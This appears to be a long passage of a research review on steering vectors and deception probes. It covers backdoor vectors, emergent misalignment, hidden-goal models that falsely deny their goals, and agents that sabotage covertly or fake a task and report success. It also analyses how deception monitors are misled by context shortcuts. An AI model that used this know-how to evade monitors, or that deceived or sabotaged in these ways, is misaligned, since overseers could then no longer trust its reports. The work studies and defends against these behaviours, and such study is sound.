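For a single function, training with different random seeds also gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. These vectors had little in common with the obvious candidate, the activation of the real concept minus the activation of the code name. A trained vector can therefore reproduce a behaviour without being the vector that fine-tuning added.

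### A shared direction with a varying size

A rank-one LoRA update adds b(a·u) to a layer's output, where u is the layer's input. Any two of these additions have an absolute cosine similarity of exactly one, however much a·u varies with u, because cosine similarity does not depend on length and its absolute value does not depend on sign. In the table, b has length one and the two inputs are equally common.

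| Amount a·u on two inputs | Absolute cosine | Mean amount | Share of average squared length from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 and 4.1 | 1 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 4 | 64% |
| −4 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Only the update with amounts of 3.9 and 4.1 is nearly constant. The update with amounts of −4 and 4 has no constant part, and later layers can use its sign to distinguish the inputs. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they write that the adapter "conditionally" adds a vector along a single direction. Their extracted vectors have a fixed size, so the success of those vectors is better evidence for a constant shift than the cosines are.

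In what amounts to a direct test, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained rank-one adapters in a single layer and then steered the original models along the first principal component of the adapter's outputs. A rank-one adapter has only one output direction, so steering keeps that direction but adds a fixed amount along it instead of one that varies with the input. They measured how often the models correctly described their own training, for example by answering that they write insecure code.

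| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one LoRA | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fixed vector from the LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Fixing the amount lowered the scores by at most nine percentage points. However, the scores measure what the models report about themselves, so they don't show whether the fixed vector would also make a model write equally insecure code.

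A change can also have few dimensions and still vary with the input. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the original model answered 36.3% of a task's questions correctly. Replacing its activations along 16 directions with the fine-tuned model's recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The replacement values could differ from question to question, so this result isn't evidence that 16 constants would have worked.

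### How an unconditional vector produces conditional behaviour

In Wang and colleagues' backdoor task, a vector that they always added at the last token made the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. A small example shows how attention can do this. Suppose that an attention head gives 100 tokens a score of zero each, so each gets 1% of the attention. One of them is the trigger, and its value vector pushes the answer 3 units towards the risky option. The added vector changes the query so that the trigger's score rises to 6. The trigger then gets

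e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99) ≈ 80%

of the attention and contributes about 2.4 units. If the added vector also pushes the answer directly by 1 unit towards the safe option, the model leans 1.4 units towards risk with the trigger and 1 unit towards safety without it. The vector is the same in both cases, and the condition comes from the trigger's key.

Adding a vector at every position changes the keys too. If the query q changes by δ_q and every key k changes by the same δ_k, the new score is

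(q + δ_q)·(k + δ_k) = q·k + δ_q·k + (q + δ_q)·δ_k.

The last term is the same for all keys, so it cancels in the softmax, and only δ_q·k changes the attention weights. Real models deviate somewhat from this because normalisation and positional encoding make the shifts differ between tokens.

Meral and colleagues give a related result for image generators, where image tokens attend to both image and text tokens. Suppose that an image token gives a share s of its attention to the text, and a constant vector shifts every text key by δ but leaves the image keys and the query unchanged. The new share s′ satisfies

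s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × exp(q·δ/√n),

where n is the dimension of the head. Since q depends on the prompt and on the part of the image, the same δ changes attention by different amounts. To check that this route matters, they let the image tokens read the text keys and values of the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the steering vectors' gain in rendering text remained, and 10.5% of their gain on a score of human preference.

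The backdoor vector generalised poorly beyond the kind of example used in training. With the vector, the model was less accurate than the original model on a test of whether it could report that it had a backdoor. LoRA also failed this test, so the vector's failure doesn't show that reporting the backdoor requires an input-dependent update.

### Identifying the training topic from unrelated text

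*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on narrow data. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

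The Activation Difference Lens uses no fine-tuning data. It runs each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the differences between their activations at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. If all texts begin with the same marker, the difference at that marker is automatically the same for every text, but its direction can still be informative.

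They interpreted the mean differences in two main ways. First, they inserted a scaled copy of the difference into a short prompt with a pattern of repeated tokens and looked at which tokens the model predicted next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top prediction was "Culinary". Second, they added the difference while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cake model wrote about a method of baking cakes.

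Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required details. Some agents could also question the original and fine-tuned models.

| Agent's information | Questions to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
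|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The mean difference on unrelated text reveals more about the training than 50 questions do, and it can do so even if it is only a small part of the total change. The agent's success therefore doesn't measure how constant the change is.

To see what the shift does, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the mean difference with the original model's component. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. A Qwen model and a Llama model became better at predicting ordinary text. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse at it, but control directions, which they took from differences between random tokens in chat data, had about the same effect.

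They interpret the shift as a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same topic, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that topic all the time, and the training data contain no other text on which this would make its predictions worse. The effect of even a weak common theme can accumulate. Suppose that each of 10,000 examples pulls the activations by 0.1 in a shared direction and by 1 in a random direction. The shared pulls add up to 1,000, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about √10,000 = 100.

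If a uniform topic causes the traces, mixing in other text should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added varying amounts of web text. The traces were much weaker with 4,000 web texts, and with 40,000 none of the agents achieved an average grade above 2. Mixing in text can also weaken the trained behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

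### Why narrowly fine-tuned test models can mislead

Safety researchers often use narrow fine-tuning to give a model a known flaw, then test whether a detection method finds it. They call such a model a model organism. They hope that a method that works on it would also detect the same flaw if it arose during ordinary training, where the data are much more varied.

Minder and colleagues' results weaken that inference. General chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a somewhat broader domain left weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning did. When they compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, the auditing agent did about as well as before, even though the differences now included all the effects of chat training. So a method could succeed on a model organism by picking up a strong constant shift that would be faint or absent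 in a model that acquired the same flaw through broad training.

A researcher could help separate these explanations by training model organisms with different amounts of unrelated text. After confirming that each one still shows the flaw, the researcher would run the detection method on all of them. If the method stops working as the shift shrinks, even though the flaw remains, it was probably detecting the shift.

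### Trained behaviour from a single mean difference

Some studies have added a mean difference to the original model to see whether this produces the trained behaviour. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with the tendency to give in to cues such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. They took the mean difference in activations between a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and its base model at one early layer. With this vector added at the answer position, the base model chose the suggested wrong answer on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

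However, the vector did not reproduce the rest of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Without a cue, the steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, against 79% for the fine-tuned model. Some of the steered model's agreement may therefore come from its inability to answer the questions correctly. In addition, 45 of the 120 test items shared a question with an item used to compute the vector.

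Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to behave badly in many areas after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took six models and averaged the activation differences between each one and a version of it fine-tuned on insecure code, then added that average to the original model's activations. The table shows the share of coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, for four of the six models.

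| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

In Gemma and Llama, the vector produced harmful answers that the fine-tuned models rarely gave, so it did more than reproduce what they had learned. Its size is part of the reason for caution, because Cao, Lou and colleagues multiplied the vectors by three and, in Qwen3.5-27B, added them at four layers (22 to 25). If the vectors at those layers are similar, the total by layer 25 is about twelve times the average shift from fine-tuning. In a separate test of different strengths, unscaled vectors led to harmful answers only 0.32% of the time.

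The direction seems to matter, because vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. These experiments show what an enlarged shift can do, but they are much weaker evidence that a shift of the original size explains the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The comparison at normal strength is also inexact because the team added the vectors only to the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply.

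Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested both adding and removing a shift. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model told to love cats, for example, writes number sequences, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers starts to prefer cats. The team measured the student's mean shift from the original model, giving both the same neutral system prompt. Adding the shift to the original model produced the preference. Resetting the student's component along that direction to its value in the original model removed more than half of the preference.

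This result may depend on the training method. The learned vector was weaker and less consistent after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, and the student acquired the preference only with LoRA. Much of the other evidence in language models also comes from LoRA. But near-constant shifts can arise without LoRA. Leaving aside Minder and colleagues' traces, Meral and colleagues used constant vectors to reproduce most of the gains of two fully fine-tuned generators.

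### Training the constant instead of averaging it

A mean difference measures the constant part of the change made by fine-tuning, while a vector trained by gradient descent measures how much any constant shift could achieve. Meral and colleagues compared the two on six image generators fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. Mean differences recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain in reward, whereas vectors trained to match the fine-tuned generators' predictions recovered 90–96%.

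For some rewards, the mean difference was too small. On one preference score, lengthening the mean differences to the size of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. On text rendering, the mean differences pointed in the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to them kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain. A constant can therefore achieve nearly everything that fine-tuning did even though fine-tuning worked largely in another way. A weak effect from the mean difference doesn't rule out a successful constant.

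Training only such constants is known as bias-only adaptation. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, training one vector per layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 29.3% to 79.9%. Full fine-tuning reached 86.5% and LoRA 85.4%. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.

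Part of a gain this large can come from something simpler than new reasoning ability. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector was present at every token but changed the output mostly at the first one, where several openings were plausible.

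### Where a constant falls short of LoRA

A constant shift works less well near a model's output. Cai and colleagues found that LoRA remained effective when trained at a single late layer, whereas a fixed vector plateaued early. Keeping a single direction but letting the size of the shift vary from token to token improved performance at all four late layers they tested. Adding the same number of parameters while keeping the size constant did not, so the improvement came from the variation.

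In these late layers, the learned amounts clustered near zero and one, as if the model were switching the vector on and off. Cai and colleagues suggest that the many layers after an early constant can make its effect depend on the input, while a late constant has few layers after it that could do this. That fits the backdoor example, where the attention mechanism needs at least one later attention layer.

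The gap between the original and the target model also affects how well a constant shift works. When Cai and colleagues replaced the reinforcement-learning teacher with other kinds of teacher, steering became much less effective and sometimes collapsed. As the gap widened, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the fixed vectors. Similarly, when Meral and colleagues taught an image generator to draw six fictional people, constant vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. But they detected no advantage for LoRA in most of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Constants seem to work best for bringing out what a model can already do.

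Even on the same task, a constant shift can do worse than LoRA in one model and better in another. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared one trained vector per layer with LoRA on ListOps, a test of long nested operations on lists. In Qwen3-4B, the vectors reached 65.3% accuracy, LoRA 78.0% and full fine-tuning 77.1%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors reached 64.6%, LoRA 60.0% and full fine-tuning 66.2%.

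### Why a monitor needs a reference model

If fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every activation that a probe reads, all the scores move by w·d and the probe's AUROC stays the same. The shift can change how often an existing monitor raises false alarms, but it can't help distinguish one message from another.

Training a new probe inside the fine-tuned model doesn't help. A common choice for w is the mean activation on positive examples, μ₊, minus the mean on negative examples, μ₋. After fine-tuning, this becomes

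(μ₊ + d) − (μ₋ + d) = μ₊ − μ₋,

and d has dropped out. If d makes the model slightly more willing to conceal things in every conversation, then no contrast between its own conversations will isolate it. Comparing the model with its original on the same text gives d directly.

A developer can prepare to look for such a shift by saving the model before each stage of fine-tuning, along with a fixed set of neutral texts. If the saved model already has a disposition to deceive, subtracting its activations from those of the later model removes the signal of that disposition. A disposition acquired in pretraining may have no suitable reference model. Training a classifier to tell the two models' activations apart would not solve the problem, since it could succeed using differences unrelated to deception.

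Comparing a model with a reference model might reveal a backdoor before anyone finds the trigger. If the backdoor works through an unconditional vector, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, the shift is present on neutral text even while the behaviour looks normal. But with a LoRA update, the amount a·u can be close to zero until the trigger appears, in which case a comparison on neutral text would find almost nothing.

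## Training a deception probe that reads the response and not only the context

A reference model helps find a shift that fine-tuning adds to every message. Prompts also add shifts, which differ between conversations. If most of the deceptive training examples come with one kind of prompt and most of the honest ones with another, a probe can learn the shift from the prompt and still appear to detect deception well.

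### The instruction-pair probe

Much of the recent work on deception probes starts from one that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues presented in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* sets out the method:

1. Take a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. One contains the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other has "deceptive" in place of "honest".
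3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict, from these activations, which instruction the conversation contained.
5. Score a new reply by averaging over its tokens.

The probe transferred well from these facts to more complex kinds of deception. It reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests in which, for example, a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

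The probe also raises false alarms. When Natarajan and colleagues retrained it on Gemma 2 9B for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, it flagged many harmless requests for fiction. In another case, the system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned, in a passage that *The Truth Was Never Gone* quotes, that the score depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception.

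This is unsurprising given the training labels. The reply is the same in both conversations, so every difference between the two sets of activations comes from the instruction. No training example contains a lie that the model chose to tell. Attention can carry information from the instruction to every later token, and if it adds roughly the same vector d to each of them, a probe that detects d will classify the training set perfectly. That vector might represent an intention to deceive, the topic of deception, the playing of a part, or the word "deceptive" itself. The instruction introduces all of these together, so the labels provide no way to distinguish them.

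Leaving out the last five tokens does not solve this. Natarajan and colleagues explain that it keeps the probe from detecting whether the statement turns out to be true. But each statement appears under both instructions, so its truth alone could never predict the label. The final tokens could instead reveal whether the reply obeys the instruction, because a true statement follows the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to deceive.

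In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu ran a version of the procedure in which the inserted replies stated nothing that could be false. The probe still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when the training and test sets shared conversations. When conversations and wordings were both held out, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95, depending on the layer. A developer who saw only these figures might mistakenly think that the probe detected lies.

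### A probe that detects only role-play

Suppose a probe's scores have a mean of 0 in ordinary conversations and 4 in role-play, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and deception doesn't change either mean. In the test set, 90% of the deceptive examples and 10% of the honest ones are role-play.

The pooled AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest example in which the deceptive example scores higher. When only the deceptive example is role-play, the difference between the scores (deceptive minus honest) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

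| Deceptive example | Honest example | Share of pairs | Chance that the deceptive one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Ordinary | 81% | 0.998 |
| Role-play | Role-play | 9% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 9% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | Role-play | 1% | 0.002 |

The weighted average is 0.898, so the pooled AUROC is about 0.90, but within role-play and within ordinary conversations it is exactly 0.50. If p is the share of deceptive examples that are role-play and q is the share of honest ones, the pooled figure is

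AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.498 × (p − q).

The same probe scores 0.5 if the shares are equal and 0.10 if they are swapped. A dataset's mix of contexts can therefore make one probe look excellent, useless or worse than chance.

The weakness shows up sooner at a low false-positive rate. Limiting false alarms to 1% of honest examples requires a threshold of about 5.3, which 10% of role-play messages exceed. Because role-play makes up 10% of the honest examples and 90% of the deceptive ones, the monitor flags 1% of the honest examples and catches only 9% of the deceptive ones. On a product made entirely for role-play, the same threshold would flag 10% of all messages, and deceptive messages would be no more likely to be flagged than honest ones.

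Subtracting a control score fixes the probe only if the control comes from the same context. Natarajan and colleagues subtract a probe's median score on the control dataset Alpaca. This shifts every score by the same constant, so no AUROC changes, and if that median is 0, the role-play score stays at 4.

A context-matched control instead subtracts the honest role-play median from role-play scores and the honest ordinary median from ordinary scores. This lowers the pooled AUROC of this probe to 0.5, which shows that it reads only the context. The toy probe with weights (1, 1) would stay above 0.5 because it also reads honesty.

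### Does the probe detect intent or context?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. They calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (pair of instructions) | 70.6% | 71.0% |
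| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

With the default instructions, AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest score was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The pair for lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this choice used the test labels. The single pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721.

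They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a reply, because changing the instructions has a large effect while changing the facts has little. They seem right to rule out content, but the design had already removed it as a cue by putting the same facts in both classes. A probe that reads only the context would also depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the facts, so we can't tell from the 70.6% whether the probes detect intent or only read the context.

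Two other results from the study somewhat support the intent reading. Probes trained on instructions for harmless behaviour, such as joking or role-playing, formed a separate cluster, so the deception probes do not respond to just any unusual instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe outperformed the default one on 12 of these datasets. However, they produced the datasets by prompting the model to show the behaviour or to avoid it. A probe that detects a prompt about forgery would do well on the forgery dataset even if it could not detect an intention to forge.

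Separating the two readings takes cases in which the context and the intention disagree.

| Case | Score if the probe reads context | Score if the probe reads intent |
|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive, and lies | High | High |
| Told to deceive, but answers truthfully | High | Low |
| Not told to deceive, but lies | Low | High |
| Asked for a story about a swindler | High | Low |

The false alarms on fiction and on the truthful Boeing answer both fit the context column, but they are only examples. Nobody has measured how often comparable prompts cause false alarms.

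Jayabahu came closer to a direct test with a simple game in which a model holds a secret bit and is told to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Models sometimes tell the rival the truth anyway, and an instruction probe that reads intent should score those replies lower than the lies. Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings of the instructions and tested each on the remaining one, but only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful replies. On those two, the AUROC for picking out the lies was 0.607 and 0.080. These are small samples from a single-token game, and the probes read the position just before the answer. Still, a probe that tracked intent should not have ranked nearly all the truthful replies above the lies for one of the wordings.

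### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can also learn the wrong thing from honest data. Jayabahu trained probes to predict the secret bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so no amount of such data can show which of the two a probe has learned. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the secret bit has an AUROC of 1 − A for the answer the task calls for.

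The main test used a Gemma 2 9B model trained with reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. At the final layer, the ally-trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. Probes that Jayabahu trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. All the test conversations were with rivals, so a constant shift for "this is a rival" could not have affected either figure. The ally-trained probes tracked the expected answer instead of the true bit.

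The improvement may come partly from training on both groups, which roughly doubled the number of examples and supplied correct labels for conversations with rivals. A developer may not have those labels before catching a model in a lie. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy. Simple copying is a less likely explanation when the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In that case, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers.

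Checking a probe on additional honest conversations would not have revealed the problem. Jayabahu trained two probes that differed only in the system prompt used during training. In one version of the game on Llama 3.1 8B, both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

A probe can also track obedience instead of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with sums, using a system prompt that required answers in square brackets. They compared probe scores for correct answers in round brackets and wrong answers in square brackets. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170 for telling correct from wrong, so it usually scored the obedient wrong answer as more honest. All but one of the other earlier probes also had AUROCs below 0.4. This may explain the Boeing case, where the truthful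 answer went against the spokesperson's brief.

One of those probes was trained on DolusChat, a dataset that gives a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt. Because the prompt could not predict the label, the probe did not depend on it. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, when von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Yet it scored 0.032 on the bracket test. Using the same prompt for both replies keeps the probe from using the context as a shortcut, but the replies can still differ in how obedient or probable they are.

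To break the link between truth and obedience, the team added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The training set included both answers, each labeled true or false, so the true answer was always the disobedient one. The resulting probe scored 0.976 with a shared persona prompt and at least 0.900 on the persona data in each of three models. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but this is less impressive because the team had designed the training data to remove that confusion. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the team's three tests for shortcuts but scored only 0.171 with a shared persona prompt.

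### Comparing two responses to the same scenario

The most direct way to control for context in an evaluation is to compare the probe's scores for a deceptive and a truthful response to the same scenario. The paired AUROC is the share of scenarios in which the deceptive response scores higher. Any amount the scenario adds to both scores cancels out.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to a detector that had looked excellent. Its scenarios come from DolusChat, in which a user asks a model about sensitive information it holds. For example, a museum's AI might know that a prized vase is probably a fake. The detector's pooled AUROC was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the team had instructed the model to deceive in most of the deceptive responses. Only 271 of 2,979 cases for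 the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one involved deception without an instruction.

| Model and detector's training data | Paired AUROC, spontaneous deception |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own responses | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, existing responses | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the model's own responses | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, existing responses | 0.53 |

For instructed deception, the paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. But at the threshold used, the detector caught 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. Instructed lies made up more than 90% of the deceptive responses, so the pooled figure barely reflected the missed spontaneous lies.

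Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the detector's weaker results on spontaneous lies to the subtlety of those lies, rather than to the detector reading the instruction. Some of the lies disclose the damaging fact almost as openly as the truthful response does. In one scenario, a logistics system had let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts. The truthful and deceptive responses both admitted this in nearly the same words, and the detector gave each a score of 0.09. The results for detectors trained on existing responses support this explanation, since the two responses in each training pair shared a prompt and the detectors therefore had no reason to learn an instruction. A fairer comparison would use instructed and spontaneous lies that independent judges had rated as equally blatant.

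Pooling can also inflate the AUROC of methods that do not use activations. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) scores responses by the model's confidence and warns that a pooled AUROC partly measures which prompt produced the response. For a Qwen model, one score had an AUROC of 0.732 in the within-condition analysis and 0.793 when the pool included prompts that asked for falsehoods.

A good paired AUROC does not make a usable monitor, however. Take 100 scenarios whose baseline scores are at least 10 points apart, and let deception add exactly 1 point in each. The paired AUROC is 1. But only 1% of all deceptive–honest pairs come from the same scenario, and the rest are decided by the baselines, so the pooled AUROC is

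0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

This probe distinguishes the responses perfectly within each scenario, but no single threshold would work across scenarios. The paired figure measures whether the probe can distinguish the responses at all, and the pooled figure measures whether it can do so without information about the scenario.

### Deception datasets that resemble tests

A deception dataset may differ from ordinary conversation in ways unrelated to deception. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish evaluations from real use, then applied it to four deception datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had collected or built.

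| Dataset | Prompts that the probe classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 94.2% |
| Role-playing | 80.59% |
| AI Liar | 37.04% |

If a researcher compares deceptive replies from these datasets with ordinary chat, a direction for "this is a test" could separate them nearly as well as a direction for deception. Drawing the honest replies from the same dataset should help, but may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively observed that conversations with scripted deceptive actions tended to look more test-like than those with honest ones.

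The percentages depend on a fallible classifier. Its AUROC was 0.816 on the dataset used to choose the threshold, and it sometimes mistook real users' maths questions for tests. A high score could reflect a formal layout as much as anything the model represents about being tested. A deception probe could use either as a shortcut. Researchers can check for this by comparing honest and deceptive replies that have similar scores on the evaluation probe.

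### The strongest results in favour of deception probes

*Telling FIBS* provides the best evidence that probes can detect more than the context. Its training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's final reply states something that it has reason to believe is false. In about three quarters of them, a follow-up question asks about an earlier answer, as in this example:

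| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | Honest |
| Truthful | No | False |
| Deceptive | Yes | False |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

When the four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to use the relation between them. The FIBS team also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and message count.

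The team tested the probes on agents that work through long tasks with software tools. In some episodes, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, the team inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the replies "Yes" and "No". The contrast score is the probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", or the reverse, depending on which reply would be the lie. The subtraction removes any amount that the context adds equally to both scores.

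On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, another set of sabotage tasks, the best probe had 98.0% and the best text monitor 97.6%. The probes' advantage was much larger when few false alarms were allowed. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless steps, one probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3. The team set each threshold on the test data, so recall on new data could be lower.

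A probe that read only the instruction to sabotage would do poorly here, because the harmless steps include those the agent took before starting the side task. In one episode that the team plots, the score crosses the threshold just as the sabotage begins. But the sabotage steps also come later in the episode than the harmless ones, so the score could reflect position. Reporting a separate AUROC for steps from sabotage episodes, matched by position, would strengthen the case.

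The team also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text, using eight models that deny a hidden goal they acquired through fine-tuning. Seven came from earlier work, and the team trained the eighth. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. The prompt can't explain this result because the text was identical, but a constant shift from fine-tuning could, since the two models have different weights.

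A stricter comparison kept both the model and the prompt fixed. The team chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to another answer. It sampled each hinted prompt repeatedly to collect both replies that kept the model's original answer and replies that abandoned it. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the most flexible probe separated the two groups almost perfectly. The team could also separate them almost perfectly by asking the model whether the hint had changed its answer and measuring the probabilities it gave to admitting or denying this. Asking a simple question could therefore apparently reveal the information that the probe detected in those models.

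One fine-tuned model had a hidden goal of steering paying customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to paying customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers in both cases. The team suggests that the model's free-user persona does not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, a probe may detect nothing until the context that activates the goal appears.

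In *AgentDecept*, agents deceived during everyday tasks without being told to. One agent, asked to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable, wrote a fake label, sent it and reported success. The benchmark's 477 tasks put agents under some pressure, such as a notice from an authority or a broken tool, and each has a version without the pressure. Agents often reported honestly under pressure. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash deceived in 77 of the 468 runs that the judge could decide. Comparing honest and deceptive reports under the same kind of pressure could therefore help test whether a probe reads the response or only the context, but the published probe results pool all the runs.

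In those pooled results, the falsification probe from the first section caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs when the threshold allowed alarms on 1% of neutral turns, but all 37 at 5%. A run lasts about 16 turns on average, though, and an alarm on any turn would interrupt it. If alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would affect

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

of harmless runs, and a 5% rate would affect 56%. Alarms caused by a shared context would cluster in fewer runs, so the real figures may be lower.

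The team fed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents that wrote the reports. The results therefore show that a second model's activations can reveal a false report, which is useful for monitoring. They provide little evidence about whether a probe can detect the original agent's intention.

### Crossing context with label

The role-play problem disappears if deception is equally common in every context in the training set. A mean-difference probe shows why. Let r be the shift that role-play adds to the activations and e the difference that deception makes, and let p and q again be the shares of deceptive and honest examples that are role-play. The probe's direction is then

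w = e + (p − q)·r.

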